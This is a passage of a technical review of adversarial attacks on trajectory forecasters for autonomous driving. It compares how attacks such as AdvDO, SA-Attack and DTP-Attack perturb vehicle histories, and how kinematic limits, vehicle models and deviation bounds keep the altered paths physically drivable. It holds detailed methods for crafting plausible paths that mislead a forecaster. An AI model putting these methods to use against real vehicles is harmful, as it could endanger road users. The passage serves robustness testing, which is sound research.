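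Such violations probably happen often. Zhang and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each coordinate separately, with a learning rate of 0.01. If the coordinates are in metres, each coordinate moves by about a centimetre per round. When neighbouring positions move in opposite directions, one round can add 0.64 m/s³ of jerk, more than half the lateral jerk limit for nuScenes.

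*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2022) scales the perturbation of each state in the history by a separate factor, so a violation at one time step need not shrink the perturbations at other steps. This is straightforward when each limit applies to a single state, such as a maximum distance from the original position. But acceleration and jerk depend on several positions, so shrinking one perturbation can create a violation at a neighbouring step.

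Rescaling also requires the original track to be within the limits, since otherwise even θ = 0 fails. Tan, Wang and Kantaros assume that it is. Limits set at three standard deviations exclude some recorded tracks by design, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how their attack handles those tracks.

The three positions after the altered stretch matter more for the last position in the history than the other unaltered positions in the checks. If the checks stopped at the last history position, the jerk limit would let it move 13 cm sideways on its own. Including the three real future positions reduces this to 4.5 cm. This matters for a forecaster such as FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions in the history.

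On nuScenes, the same checks make the 1 m deviation bound almost redundant. For a car driving straight at a steady speed, the jerk limits stop any position in a four-position history from moving more than about 27 cm sideways or 98 cm along the road, wherever the other three are placed. Apolloscape has looser limits and six positions in each history, so the search can move positions the full metre, either sideways or along the road.

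### Results in 2022

Zhang and colleagues tested GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++ on 100 randomly chosen scenarios from each of three datasets: Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes. Each white-box attack targeted a single forecast and aimed to increase the ADE, the FDE, or the error to the left, right, front or rear. On average, the ADE rose by 167% and the FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, half a lane width.

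These averages hide large differences. The table gives the ADE in metres before and after the attack:

| Forecaster | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The increase ranges from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Averaging the percentages gives the most weight to forecasters with low initial errors. Initial errors on Apolloscape are low partly because its forecasts cover only 3 seconds, compared with 5 for NGSIM and 6 for nuScenes. In metres, the mean error over the ten combinations roughly doubled, from 3.9 to 7.8 m.

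Strict limits on acceleration and jerk did not protect every forecaster. NGSIM has by far the strictest limits, and GRIP++ and FQA lost relatively little accuracy there, but the error of Trajectron++ more than quadrupled.

Other researchers have questioned whether the limits kept the paths drivable. Cao and colleagues found curvature violations. In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) re-implemented the search attack and reported that about 10% of the resulting paths needed accelerations above 6 m/s², which they treat as the most an ordinary car can usually manage. The Apolloscape limit of 9.914 m/s² allows this, but the nuScenes limits keep combined acceleration to at most 2.7 m/s². Yin and colleagues do not say which dataset the figure describes. If it includes nuScenes paths, their version must have used other limits or computed acceleration differently. When Cao and colleagues reran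 the attack on nuScenes with corrected limits, most of the added error disappeared.

### A tighter deviation bound

On Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues also varied the deviation bound:

| Deviation bound | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Average sideways deviation | Average deviation along the road | Attacks beyond 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| 0.2 m | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |

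The tighter bound reduced the deviation along the road much more than the sideways deviation, which the kinematic limits may explain. If the positions of a car at a steady speed are shifted alternately 20 cm forwards and backwards, its acceleration changes by up to 3.2 m/s² and its jerk by up to 12.8 m/s³. Both are within the Apolloscape limits for movement along the road, so only the deviation bound restricts the search in that direction. The same shifts sideways exceed the lateral limits of 1.912 m/s² and 3.154 m/s³. Those limits were already restricting the search when the bound was 1 m, so tightening the bound had less effect.

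The 0.2 m result is also more physically plausible. At 2 Hz, shifts of up to 20 cm can change the estimated acceleration by at most 3.2 m/s², which tires can produce on a dry road. With the 1 m bound, the Apolloscape limits let a car speed up at 9.9 m/s², which almost no road car can do.

### Searching without kinematic limits

*DTP-Attack* starts from a randomly altered history that already misleads the forecaster and moves it back towards the original. Each round has an orthogonal step, which moves the altered history at right angles to the direction of the original and barely changes the distance between them, and a forward step, which moves it towards the original. If a step would bring the error below the threshold, the search tries a smaller one. In one example on Apolloscape, the perturbation, measured on the article's own scale, fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29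 after 2,007.

One of Li and colleagues' two reasons for leaving out physical limits is that rigid limits trap the search in poor solutions. This objection applies more to the rescaling rule than to the limits themselves. For small changes to a fairly straight path, acceleration and jerk are linear in the positions, so any path halfway between two permitted paths is also permitted, and the limits alone do not trap the search. The experiments cannot isolate the effect of physical limits either, because Li and colleagues compared their attack with two other black-box searches but confined those to the perturbation sizes that their own attack had found.

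Their other reason, which Yin and colleagues share, is that fixed limits cannot suit both motorways and junctions. This criticism is fair for limits taken from a whole dataset, but a tyre-grip limit already adapts because the curvature it allows falls as speed rises.

The article reports two kinds of attack. A manoeuvre attack tries to shift the forecast by at least 2 m to one side or 3 m along the road, so that the car appears to be turning, braking or accelerating. An accuracy attack tries to raise the ADE or FDE above a threshold. Each combination of forecaster and dataset uses 100 scenarios:

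| Forecaster and dataset | Success of manoeuvre attacks | ADE in accuracy attacks (m) | Reported perturbation in accuracy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 → 8.27 | 0.21 |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 → 4.68 | 0.29 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 → 8.15 | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 → 4.23 | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 → 4.05 | 0.45 |

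A successful manoeuvre attack must pass the vehicle-model check from *SA-Attack*. Li and colleagues do not say how many attacks failed this check. Once their search has a starting path, every later path meets the error criterion, so an attack fails only if the search finds no starting path or the vehicle model rejects the final path.

The vehicle model probably rejected most of the paths that make up the missing 19% to 59%. In every combination, the average forecast shifts are just above the thresholds, at 2.01 to 2.33 m sideways and 3.01 to 3.21 m along the road, which would be unlikely if many scenarios had never met the criterion. This reasoning doesn't hold if Li and colleagues left failed scenarios out of the averages.

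The check may be lenient. The model Yin and colleagues describe limits how quickly curvature can change along the path, but it builds the path at the scenario's average speed and does not limit acceleration or braking. Li and colleagues do not list the limits they applied, so a path that passed the check could still require impossible acceleration.

The accuracy attacks raised the ADE to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. Li and colleagues report no success rate for these attacks and do not say that they removed paths that failed the vehicle model. The ADE figures therefore do not show how much error a driven car could cause.

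The multiples also depend heavily on the thresholds. The search reduces the perturbation until the error is just above the threshold, which for the ADE was 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. For Trajectron++ without a map on nuScenes, 7.5 m is about twice the normal error, and the attack produced 2.1 times the normal error. A higher threshold would have given a higher multiple, with a larger perturbation. With a map, the average error under attack was 4.05 m. At most 54% of those scenarios can have reached 7.5 m, because otherwise the average would be higher.

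### Does closeness make a path drivable?

*DTP-Attack* measures closeness as the straight-line distance between the two sets of positions. Like a deviation bound, this measure does not distinguish a steady shift from a zigzag.

Minimising distance can even favour the less drivable pattern. Suppose a forecaster takes the car's direction from its last two positions, and the attack must shift the last one 20 cm further left relative to the one before. Moving only the last position gives a distance of 20 cm. Moving the last position 10 cm left and the previous one 10 cm right changes the direction by the same amount but gives a distance of only 14 cm. The search therefore selects the second option, although it requires 50% more lateral acceleration within the history.

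Closeness does guarantee a modest acceleration if the shifts are small enough for the sampling rate. A bound of $\varepsilon$ on each position changes the acceleration by at most $4\varepsilon/\Delta t^2$. If the original driving leaves 6 m/s² of grip to spare, any perturbation within

$$\varepsilon = \frac{6\,\Delta t^2}{4}$$

stays within the grip limit at the sampled times. That is 37.5 cm at 2 Hz but only 1.5 cm at 10 Hz.

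Li and colleagues tested only at 2 Hz, where their reported perturbations of 0.12 to 0.45 are near this boundary. It is hard to tell whether they are inside it, because the article labels the figures as mean squared errors but gives them in metres. If they are squared values, the typical shift is 0.35 to 0.67 m. Either way, the figures are averages over many positions, and a single larger shift can break the limit.

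At 10 Hz the claim is false. The position-based attack of Schumann and colleagues moved positions by only 0.20 m on average, but the altered path required an acceleration of 53 m/s², which made it impossible to drive. On the same left turns, their control-based attack, which alters acceleration and curvature instead, moved positions by 0.53 m on average when the future path was unconstrained, and required a gentle 1.7 m/s².

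Slow cars are a problem even at 2 Hz, because small sideways shifts imply very tight turns. At 1 m/s, shifting a single position sideways by more than about 2.5 cm pushes the curvature above 0.2 1/m. A tester can catch such cases by running the acceleration, curvature and tyre-grip checks on every final path, and can then report the forecast error separately for paths that pass and paths that fail.

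## Perturbing acceleration and steering through a vehicle model

A control-based attack changes the acceleration and curvature of a recorded path, and a vehicle model computes the altered positions from the changed values. Every candidate path that reaches the forecaster already respects the limits on acceleration and curvature, whereas Li and colleagues check feasibility only after their search has finished.

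### The model and its inverse

The kinematic bicycle model merges a car's two front wheels into one and its two rear wheels into one, and assumes that both roll exactly in the direction they point. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, the car has a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\theta$ and a speed $v$. The control inputs are the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$. One time step changes the state as follows:

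$$v_{k+1} = v_k + a_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + v_k\,\kappa_k\,\Delta t,$$

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k\cos\theta_k\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + v_k\sin\theta_k\,\Delta t .$$

The inverse recovers the control inputs from a path using the difference formulas from the section on limits. These compute speed and heading from successive positions, then acceleration and curvature from the changes in speed and heading.

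The equations use curvature $\kappa$ instead of the front wheel's steering angle $\delta_f$. The two are related by $\kappa = \tan\delta_f / L$, where $L$ is the distance between the axles, and are nearly proportional at normal steering angles. Because $L$ doesn't appear in the equations once they are written in terms of curvature, the size of the car matters only for the curvature limit.

On its own, the vehicle model excludes almost no trajectories. The inverse model converts the eight coordinates of a four-position nuScenes history into four numbers for the initial state (two for position, plus speed and heading) and four control inputs (two accelerations and two curvatures). Even an absurd zigzag can be described this way, so excluding it requires bounds on the control inputs.

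Those bounds are much easier to enforce on control inputs than on positions. An acceleration limit on positions involves three of them at once, which is why the search attack of Zhang and colleagues shrinks every shift when one value is too high. With control inputs, each limit applies to a single number. If a gradient step raises one acceleration to 2.3 m/s² and the limit is 2 m/s², the search sets that value to 2 and leaves the others unchanged. This clipping is the exact projection that projected gradient descent requires. The model computes the path from the clipped values, so the path cannot exceed the limits at the model's time steps.

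The guarantee covers only the quantities that have limits. Bounds on acceleration and curvature do not restrict jerk, steering rate or lateral acceleration. A tester can add the tyre-grip limit by working through the path in order, because the speed at each step is known before the model applies the curvature:

$$|\kappa_k| \le \frac{\sqrt{(\mu g)^2 - a_k^2}}{v_k^2}.$$

### Moving a car 25 cm sideways

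Suppose a car travels straight at 10 m/s. The attacker steers left with a curvature of +0.01 m⁻¹ for half a second, then right with −0.01 m⁻¹ for another half second. The lateral acceleration is $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$ m/s², first to the left and then to the right.

After the first half second, the car has moved $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$ m to the left. Its heading has changed by $10 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ rad, or 2.9°, and it is moving sideways at 0.5 m/s. Over the next half second, it loses that sideways speed and moves another 0.125 m to the left. The car ends 0.25 m to the left, pointing straight ahead again, and the movement would feel ordinary to a passenger. A position-based attack that shifted a single position in a 10 Hz trajectory by the same 0.25 m would imply an acceleration of 50 m/s².

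The time step affects the computed path. At 2 Hz, the equations above give a sideways shift of 0 m after half a second, because they move the car with its old heading. Schumann and colleagues use the new speed and heading, which gives 0.25 m. The true value is 0.125 m. Both versions reach 0.25 m after a full second, but at half a second each is off by half that distance, a large error in a history of only four positions. At 10 Hz, the two versions give 0.10 m and 0.15 m after half a second.

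### AdvDO: rebuilding the path between the samples

This problem affects *AdvDO*, the attack by Cao and colleagues, because nuScenes provides only two positions per second. *AdvDO* therefore starts by building a denser path through the recorded positions.

The first guess joins the recorded positions with straight lines. The inverse model converts this path into control inputs, which are poor at first because all the turning happens at the corners. For example, if a car at 10 m/s changes heading by 0.1 rad at one recorded position, its curvature estimated at 2 Hz is 0.02 1/m. When the straight-line path is sampled at 10 Hz, the curvature is 0.1 1/m at the corner and zero everywhere else.

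An optimiser then adjusts the control inputs to reduce both the squared distance between the dense path and the recorded positions and a penalty on heading, speed, acceleration and curvature values outside a plausible range. Cao and colleagues run five steps of Adam. Many dense paths pass through the same four positions, and the penalty favours those that look like normal driving. The reconstruction is reasonable, but it cannot recover brief, hard braking that left little trace in the recorded positions.

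### AdvDO: the attack itself

The second stage starts from the reconstructed control inputs and searches for changes that worsen the forecast. Written so that the attacker wants a low value, the loss is

$$L = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert Y_t - \hat Y_t\rVert^2 + \alpha\, l_{\text{col}} + \beta\, l_{\text{bh}} + \gamma\, l_{\text{dyn}},$$

where $Y$ is the true future, $\hat Y$ is the forecast and $T$ is the number of forecast steps. The first term rewards forecast error. The collision term $l_{\text{col}}$ averages $1/(d+1)$ over the other road users, where $d$ is the distance to each in metres, so it falls from 1 at zero distance to 0.09 at 10 m. The behaviour term $l_{\text{bh}}$ penalises deviation from the original path, and $l_{\text{dyn}}$ penalises implausible dynamics. Cao and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. In each of the 30 rounds, projected gradient descent also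 clips the control inputs to hard bounds.

The hard bounds are needed, because the dynamics penalty has a flaw as Cao and colleagues print it. For each quantity $q$ with lower bound $q_{\text{lb}}$ and upper bound $q_{\text{ub}}$, it computes

$$z - S(z) + 0.5, \qquad z = \frac{q - q_{\text{lb}}}{q_{\text{ub}} - q_{\text{lb}}}, \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This penalty is zero at the lower bound and negative below it, so braking harder than the limit would lower the loss. Clipping keeps acceleration and curvature within their limits, but not speed. A reimplementation should use a penalty that rises on both sides of the permitted range.

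The gradient passes from the forecast error back through the forecaster to the positions, then through the vehicle model to the control inputs. This works because every step of the vehicle model is differentiable. An early control input has more influence than a late one because it changes more positions. An extra 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second adds 0.1 m/s of speed, which moves the car about 1 cm further after a tenth of a second and 10 cm further after one second.

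*AdvDO* has two variants. Opt-init fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets every later state change, including the current position, speed and heading. Opt-end fixes the current state and changes only the states leading up to it, which is equivalent to running the equations backwards from the present. The real car's recorded future remains drivable under Opt-end because the altered car is in the same state when that future begins.

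Cao and colleagues found that Opt-init caused larger errors, and concluded that forecasters rely heavily on the current state. That is plausible, but Opt-init's errors are harder to interpret because it changes the current state, and a car with a different current speed or heading may well have a different future. Opt-end fixes the current state, so it isolates the effect of the past more cleanly. It cannot be used against a series of forecasts, though, because each moment in the series is the current state for one of them, and fixing them all would leave nothing to change. For a series, *AdvDO* uses a longer path with a fixed starting state and sums the losses of the individual forecasts.

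Cao and colleagues report a violation rate of zero for both variants, which follows from the bounds. This confirms that the code works, but the outcome of the comparison with the search attack on this measure was already determined before the experiment.

### Extracting control inputs from positions alone

Schumann and colleagues apply the same idea to datasets that contain only positions. They skip the dense path, which is less important at their sampling rate of 10 Hz, and extract the control inputs in four steps:

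1. Divide the difference between the first two positions by $\Delta t$. Its length gives the initial speed and its direction gives the initial heading.
2. Assume that speed and heading stayed constant over the first two time steps, because no earlier position could show otherwise.
3. For each later pair of positions, compute the new speed and heading in the same way.
4. Compute acceleration and curvature from the changes.

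The assumption in the second step makes the first acceleration and the first curvature zero. If the real driver was braking at 3 m/s² when the history began, the extracted acceleration is wrong for one time step, and a relative limit of ±2 m/s² is centered on zero instead of −3 m/s². This affects one of 11 pairs of control inputs in a history of 12 positions, and would affect one of three in a nuScenes history, which has four positions.

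Schumann and colleagues' model uses the new speed and heading to update the position, so the extracted control inputs reproduce the recorded path exactly, whereas *AdvDO*'s reconstruction only approximates it. However, every measurement error also ends up in the control inputs. They therefore first smoothed the L-GAP positions with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a low-degree polynomial to a moving window of samples.

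The extraction treats a heading change of more than 90° as a switch between forward and reverse. Suppose a car rolls forward at 0.1 m/s and then backward at 0.1 m/s in the next 10 Hz sample. Without this rule, the curvature would be $\pi/(0.1 \times 0.1) \approx 314$ 1/m, a turning radius of 3 mm. With it, the speed changes sign and the acceleration is correctly extracted as −2 m/s². The rule cannot identify a car that was already reversing when the history began, because it assumes forward travel at the first position.

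Allowing negative speeds also lets the attack move a stationary car backwards. An acceleration of −2 m/s² moves it back one metre in one second. A real driver would first have to select reverse gear, a step the vehicle model does not include.

### SA-Attack: search first, redraw afterwards

*SA-Attack*, by Yin and colleagues, separates the search for a damaging history from the vehicle model. The first stage limits only how far the altered history can deviate from the real one, to 1 m. It starts from 20 random perturbations and improves them with up to 50 gradient steps. The altered positions, with a real state at each end, form a reference path that may be impossible to drive. The last state is the first position of the recorded future, so that the altered history joins that future smoothly.

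The second stage simulates a vehicle following the reference path. It uses pure pursuit, a steering rule that aims at a point some distance ahead. If that distance is $\ell$ and the target lies a distance $s$ to the side of the car's current heading, the rule asks for a curvature of

$$\kappa = \frac{2s}{\ell^2}.$$

The simulation then limits how quickly the curvature may change along the path. It adds a 20 cm arc whose curvature varies linearly with length (a clothoid), and repeats the process until it reaches the end. Finally, it samples the path at equal intervals to produce a history for the forecaster. Unlike the control inputs in *AdvDO*, the curvature cannot jump between values, just as a driver cannot turn the steering wheel instantly.

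Yin and colleagues set the look-ahead distance to twice the average speed, so a car at 10 m/s aims 20 m ahead. Substituting $\ell = 2v$ shows why the method adapts to speed:

$$v^2\kappa = v^2 \times \frac{2s}{(2v)^2} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The paths are gentle largely because the steering rule commands a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s² for a target 1 m to the side, whatever the speed. Acceleration never exceeded 1.8 m/s² in any scenario, and about 28% of the paths had a maximum between 0.02 and 0.37 m/s². In the re-implemented search attack, about 37% of paths had a maximum between 2.15 and 4.17 m/s², and about 10% exceeded 6 m/s².

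These gentle paths still raised the mean ADE from 2.57 to 5.66 m over five combinations of forecaster and dataset. Yin and colleagues credit the unconstrained first stage, which avoids the poor solutions that a constrained search can get stuck in. But the steering rule probably removes much of the shape that the first stage found. The look-ahead distance covers two seconds of travel, longer than the 1.5-second nuScenes history, so the simulated car aims past most of the altered positions.

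The handling of speed could also explain the forecast error. Sampling the path at equal distances gives the car a constant speed, even if the original driver was braking or accelerating. Suppose a car slows from 10 to 4 m/s during the history. The redrawn car travels at about 7 m/s throughout. If the forecaster extends that speed while the real car continues at 4 m/s, the forecast is 18 m too far ahead after six seconds, even if the path's shape isn't adversarial. The join is also less smooth than it looks on a map, because slowing from 7 to 4 m/s in one half-second sample takes 6 m/s² of braking. Redrawing the unaltered history in the same way and measuring the forecast error would show how much of the error comes from the lost speed information.

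*SA-Attack* does not use the forecaster in its second stage, so it also cannot correct a redrawn path that has lost its effect. *AdvDO* searches among drivable paths from the start, so its gradient accounts for what the vehicle can do.

### Small changes that add up

Yin and colleagues object that *AdvDO* paths gradually drift away from the original and then join the recorded future badly. A path can drift this way even when every control input is within its limit. A constant change in acceleration moves the car by $\tfrac12\,\delta_a t^2$, so a permitted change of 2 m/s² shifts it 2.25 m along the road in 1.5 seconds. A curvature change of 0.05 1/m at 10 m/s shifts it more than 5 m sideways in the same time, well into the next lane.

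A formula from Schumann and colleagues, in their 2026 work on defences, helps to show how much of this comes from coordination. They add random noise to the control inputs and want to know how far it moves the car. If the acceleration noise at each step is independent with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the position error after $H$ steps has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sigma = \sigma_a\,\Delta t^2\sqrt{\frac{H^3}{3}}.$$

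Over 12 steps at 10 Hz, random acceleration noise of 1 m/s² moves the car about 0.24 m. A constant change of 1 m/s² over the same period moves it 0.72 m, three times as far, because none of the steps cancel. A gradient search can easily find such coordinated changes.

Control-based attacks therefore still need a deviation bound, and clipping cannot enforce it, since each position depends on all the control inputs before it. Both groups add a penalty to the loss instead. Cao and colleagues use $d - S(d) + 0.5$ for a deviation of $d$ metres, with $S$ as above. Schumann and colleagues use $-\ln(0.9 - d)$, which becomes infinite at 0.9 m, and halve the step size whenever a step would cross that line. Before weighting, the two penalties are:

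| Deviation | Cao and colleagues | Schumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 m | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 m | 0.61 | 2.30 |
| 0.89 m | 0.68 | 4.61 |
| 1 m | 0.77 | not permitted |
| 2 m | 1.62 | not permitted |

The first penalty barely changes slope at 1 m, although Cao and colleagues describe that distance as the tolerance. With a weight of 0.1, increasing the deviation from 1 m to 2 m adds less than 0.09 to the weighted penalty. If the loss measures the forecast in metres, raising the error from 3.0 to 3.1 m improves the attacker's objective by 0.61, so exceeding the tolerance can be worthwhile even for a small increase in error. Only the second penalty is a true limit, and the search still uses most of the deviation it allows. In the ADE attack without constraints on the future path, the largest deviation averaged 0.84 m.

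In practice *AdvDO* seems to drift less than its loss allows. Cao and colleagues compared altered and original histories using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two curves get as a point travels along each. The distance was 0.25 for the search attack, 0.14 for Opt-init and 0.06 for Opt-end. Yin and colleagues' objection applies only to Opt-init, because Opt-end returns the car to its original state. But a small deviation within the history does not answer that objection for Opt-init. In the worked example, leaving out the second half of the steering keeps the car within 0.4 m of its original position after one second, but it is still moving sideways at 0.5 m/s.

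### Slow cars

Curvature estimates are unreliable for slow cars, so a control-based attack that starts from them mostly perturbs noise. For a stationary car, a tester has to set the curvature to zero or reuse the last reliable value.

Steering also has little effect at low speed. At 1 m/s, a curvature change of 0.05 1/m moves the car only 2.5 cm sideways in a second, so the attack has to rely almost entirely on acceleration. A control-based attack on slow traffic may therefore be a very weak test of a forecaster.

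The steering formula describes the middle of the rear axle, while a tracker usually reports the centre of the car. Treating them as the same point is another simplification, and it matters in tight turns. If the centre is 1.4 m ahead of the axle and follows a curve of 0.2 1/m, it moves at an angle of about 16° to the direction the body points. A heading computed from positions can then differ from the heading of the tracked box, and a forecaster that receives both would get a history that no real car produces.

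### Tyre slip

The kinematic bicycle model ignores the slight sideways slip of real tyres when a car corners. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, limit the model to lateral accelerations of up to $0.5\,\mu g$, half of what the tyres can provide. They got this figure by simulating a more detailed vehicle, with tyres, suspension and a body that leans, on curves of constant radius. Up to about that limit, the detailed vehicle needed the steering angle that the bicycle model predicts.

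With $\mu = 0.8$, the lateral acceleration limit is 3.9 m/s². A car that starts straight and uses the full curvature change of 0.05 1/m exceeds this limit above 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). At the absolute curvature limit of 0.2 1/m, the car exceeds it above 4.4 m/s. Most urban attacks that use all the permitted steering therefore leave the range in which the model is accurate.

The consequences are less serious than they sound, because the attacks perturb curvature and not steering angle. When the tyres slip, the driver needs a different steering angle from the one in the formula to follow the same path at the same speed. Above the $0.5\,\mu g$ limit, an attacker can therefore no longer convert the computed curvature into steering commands, but a car can still drive the path as long as it stays inside the friction circle.

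Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, measured the conversion's error on a real car. They drove a Hyundai Azera around a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s, fed the recorded steering and acceleration into the model, and compared the predicted and measured positions. With a time step of 0.1 s, the mean error was 0.08 m after 0.2 s and 0.40 m after 0.8 s. An attacker who simply replayed the computed commands could miss the path by as much as the perturbation within a second. Some of the error may come from the positioning system, whose standard deviation was 0.02 m or 0.4 m depending on its mode.

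A longer time step of 0.2 s reduced the error after 0.8 s to 0.33 m, although Cao and colleagues expect the model to improve as the step shrinks. A shorter step does solve the model's equations more accurately, but the real car understeered, meaning that it turned less sharply than its front wheels pointed. Moving the car with its old heading makes every turn start late, which widens the predicted path much as understeer widens the real one. The update of Schumann and colleagues starts turns early, so it would shift the error in the opposite direction.

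Adding tyres to the model helps, but substantial errors remain. Kong and colleagues' version with a simple linear tyre model still had an error of 0.27 m after 0.8 s. In *Model Validity in Observers*, Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025) tested four tyre-based models on about 45 minutes of driving in an Audi A6. On drives where lateral acceleration exceeded 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), the one-step error in sideways speed was 31% to 90% higher than on gentler drives, depending on the model. They did not test the kinematic model, and two of the three researchers also worked on the 2018 study, so this is not an independent check of the $0.5\,\mu g$ figure. The results do suggest that testing aggressive cornering requires a carefully fitted tyre model or a real car.

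### Steering and engine delay

The attack models let curvature and acceleration change instantly at each time step, whereas a steering system takes time to respond. *Real-Time Constrained Trajectory Planning and Vehicle Control for Proactive Autonomous Driving* (2019) adds this delay to the bicycle model. The planner chooses a *desired* steering angle $\delta_{\text{sp}}$, and the actual angle follows as a second-order system. In its standard form this is

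$$\ddot\delta_f = \omega_0^2\,(\delta_{\text{sp}} - \delta_f) - 2\zeta\omega_0\,\dot\delta_f,$$

where $\omega_0$ sets how quickly the wheels respond and $\zeta$ how strongly the system damps any overshoot. Even this model lets acceleration jump.

In the worked example, changing the curvature from +0.01 to −0.01 1/m turns the front wheels by 3.1° for a car with 2.7 m between its axles. The controller of Kong and colleagues limits steering to 10° per second, so this takes 0.31 s. If the car receives the original commands under this limit, it ends 0.30 m to the side instead of 0.25 m and is still moving sideways at 0.23 m/s. This remaining motion was not part of the computed attack and could easily affect a forecaster's prediction.

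A control-based attack can limit how fast steering and acceleration change by perturbing steering rate and jerk instead of curvature and acceleration. Polack and colleagues use steering rate as a control input so that the steering angle changes continuously. Clipping would keep steering rate and jerk within their limits, but curvature and acceleration would become sums of earlier inputs, just as positions are now. Keeping them within their limits would then require a penalty or a step-by-step check, and small changes to the inputs could also add up to a large change in curvature or acceleration.

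## Keeping the future path consistent with the altered past

A control-based attack can ensure that a car could drive the altered history. Manoeuvre consistency also requires that the car could then do what the original car did next, because most experiments measure forecast error against the recorded future.

### When a "wrong" forecast is right

In the hidden left turn that Schumann and colleagues describe, suppose the recorded car approaches at 6 m/s and turns on a radius of 10 m, which needs a lateral acceleration of 3.6 m/s². A position-based attack at 10 Hz moves the last position in the history 0.9 m forwards, so the car seems to have covered 1.5 m in a tenth of a second, a speed of 15 m/s. Turning on the same radius at that speed would take 22.5 m/s², nearly three times what tyres can provide on a dry road. The forecaster predicts that the car will carry on across the junction, which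 is about all a car at that speed could do, yet the experimenter records a large error.

Control-based attacks distort the car's state much less. If they can change acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and positions by up to 0.9 m, the car ends a history of about one second at most 1.9 m/s faster than the original. At 7.9 m/s the turn needs 6.2 m/s², so the driver can still make it. However, the car may now be 0.9 m ahead of the original, and at a steady speed it would be more than 3 m ahead after 1.2 seconds. A forecaster that predicted this perfectly would then have a final displacement error (FDE) of more than 3 m against the original path.

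### What the car can still reach

The reachable set contains every position a car can get to by a given time from its current position, heading and speed, within its limits on acceleration and curvature. On a dry road, a car travelling at 6 m/s can stop within 2.3 m. If it turns as tightly as its steering allows, it ends up about 4.3 m to the side after 1.2 seconds. It cannot be 15 m ahead by then, so a recorded future that puts it there at that time is out of reach.

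The range of positions a car can reach grows roughly with the square of the time. An extra acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a car 1 cm further in a tenth of a second, 1.4 m in 1.2 seconds and 36 m in 6 seconds. Over a six-second nuScenes forecast, a car whose past was slightly altered can usually get back to the later recorded positions but may be unable to match the first few. At 10 Hz, almost any change to the current state puts the next recorded position out of reach. A useful test therefore has to allow some distance between the recorded future path and the altered car's path.

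### Searching over past and future together

The remedy of Schumann and colleagues is to alter the future path along with the history. Their search works as follows:

1. Extract the acceleration and curvature at every step of the recorded path. With 12 past and 12 future positions, this gives 11 pairs of control inputs for the past and 12 for the future.
2. Add a change to each control input, within its limits, and compute the whole path with the bicycle model. The future path starts from the position, heading and speed that the altered history has produced.
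3. Run the forecaster on the altered history alone.
4. Compute the forecast error and add a penalty for the distance of both paths from the recorded ones. Then adjust all the control inputs and repeat.

Changes to the future control inputs cannot affect the forecast, because the forecaster never receives the future path. In an attack on displacement error, they serve only to bring the car back towards its recorded path. If they cannot do so without a large penalty, that penalty pushes the search to change the history instead. When the search ends, the altered future shows that the manoeuvre is still possible, at least within the limits on acceleration and curvature. Those limits omit tyre grip, so a tester should also run the friction-circle check on the future path.

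### The barrier and two ways to measure distance

The penalty for a single altered position is the logarithmic barrier from the previous section, written here for any deviation bound:

$$l(d) = -\ln(d_{\max} - d),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the recorded path and $d_{\max}$ is the deviation bound, here 0.9 m. The slope of the barrier is $1/(d_{\max}-d)$, so the resistance to further movement rises from 2.5 at a distance of 0.5 m to 10 at 0.8 m and 100 at 0.89 m.

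The barrier is averaged over the positions, so each position in a history of 12 has a weight of 1/12. This weight determines how close to the bound an attack will go. If moving one position another metre would add a metre to the forecast error, the added error and the added barrier penalty balance when $0.9 - d = 1/12$, at a distance of about 0.82 m. This rough calculation treats the positions as independent, but it agrees well with the average largest deviation of 0.84 m in the attack on average displacement error (ADE) without a future constraint.

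Schumann and colleagues measure $d$ in two ways. The time-specific distance compares the altered and recorded positions at the same moment. The path-specific distance, which they call trajectory-specific, is the shortest distance from the altered position to the line through all the recorded positions. For a car driving along a straight lane, they give:

| Altered position relative to the recorded one | Time-specific distance | Path-specific distance |
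|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m to the left | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 m ahead in the same lane | 2 m | 0 m |
| 2 m ahead and 0.5 m to the left | 2.06 m | 0.5 m |

With a bound of 0.9 m, the time-specific rule permits only the first of these positions, while the path-specific rule permits all three. Schumann and colleagues use the path-specific distance for the future because making the same turn slightly earlier or later does not change the maneuver.

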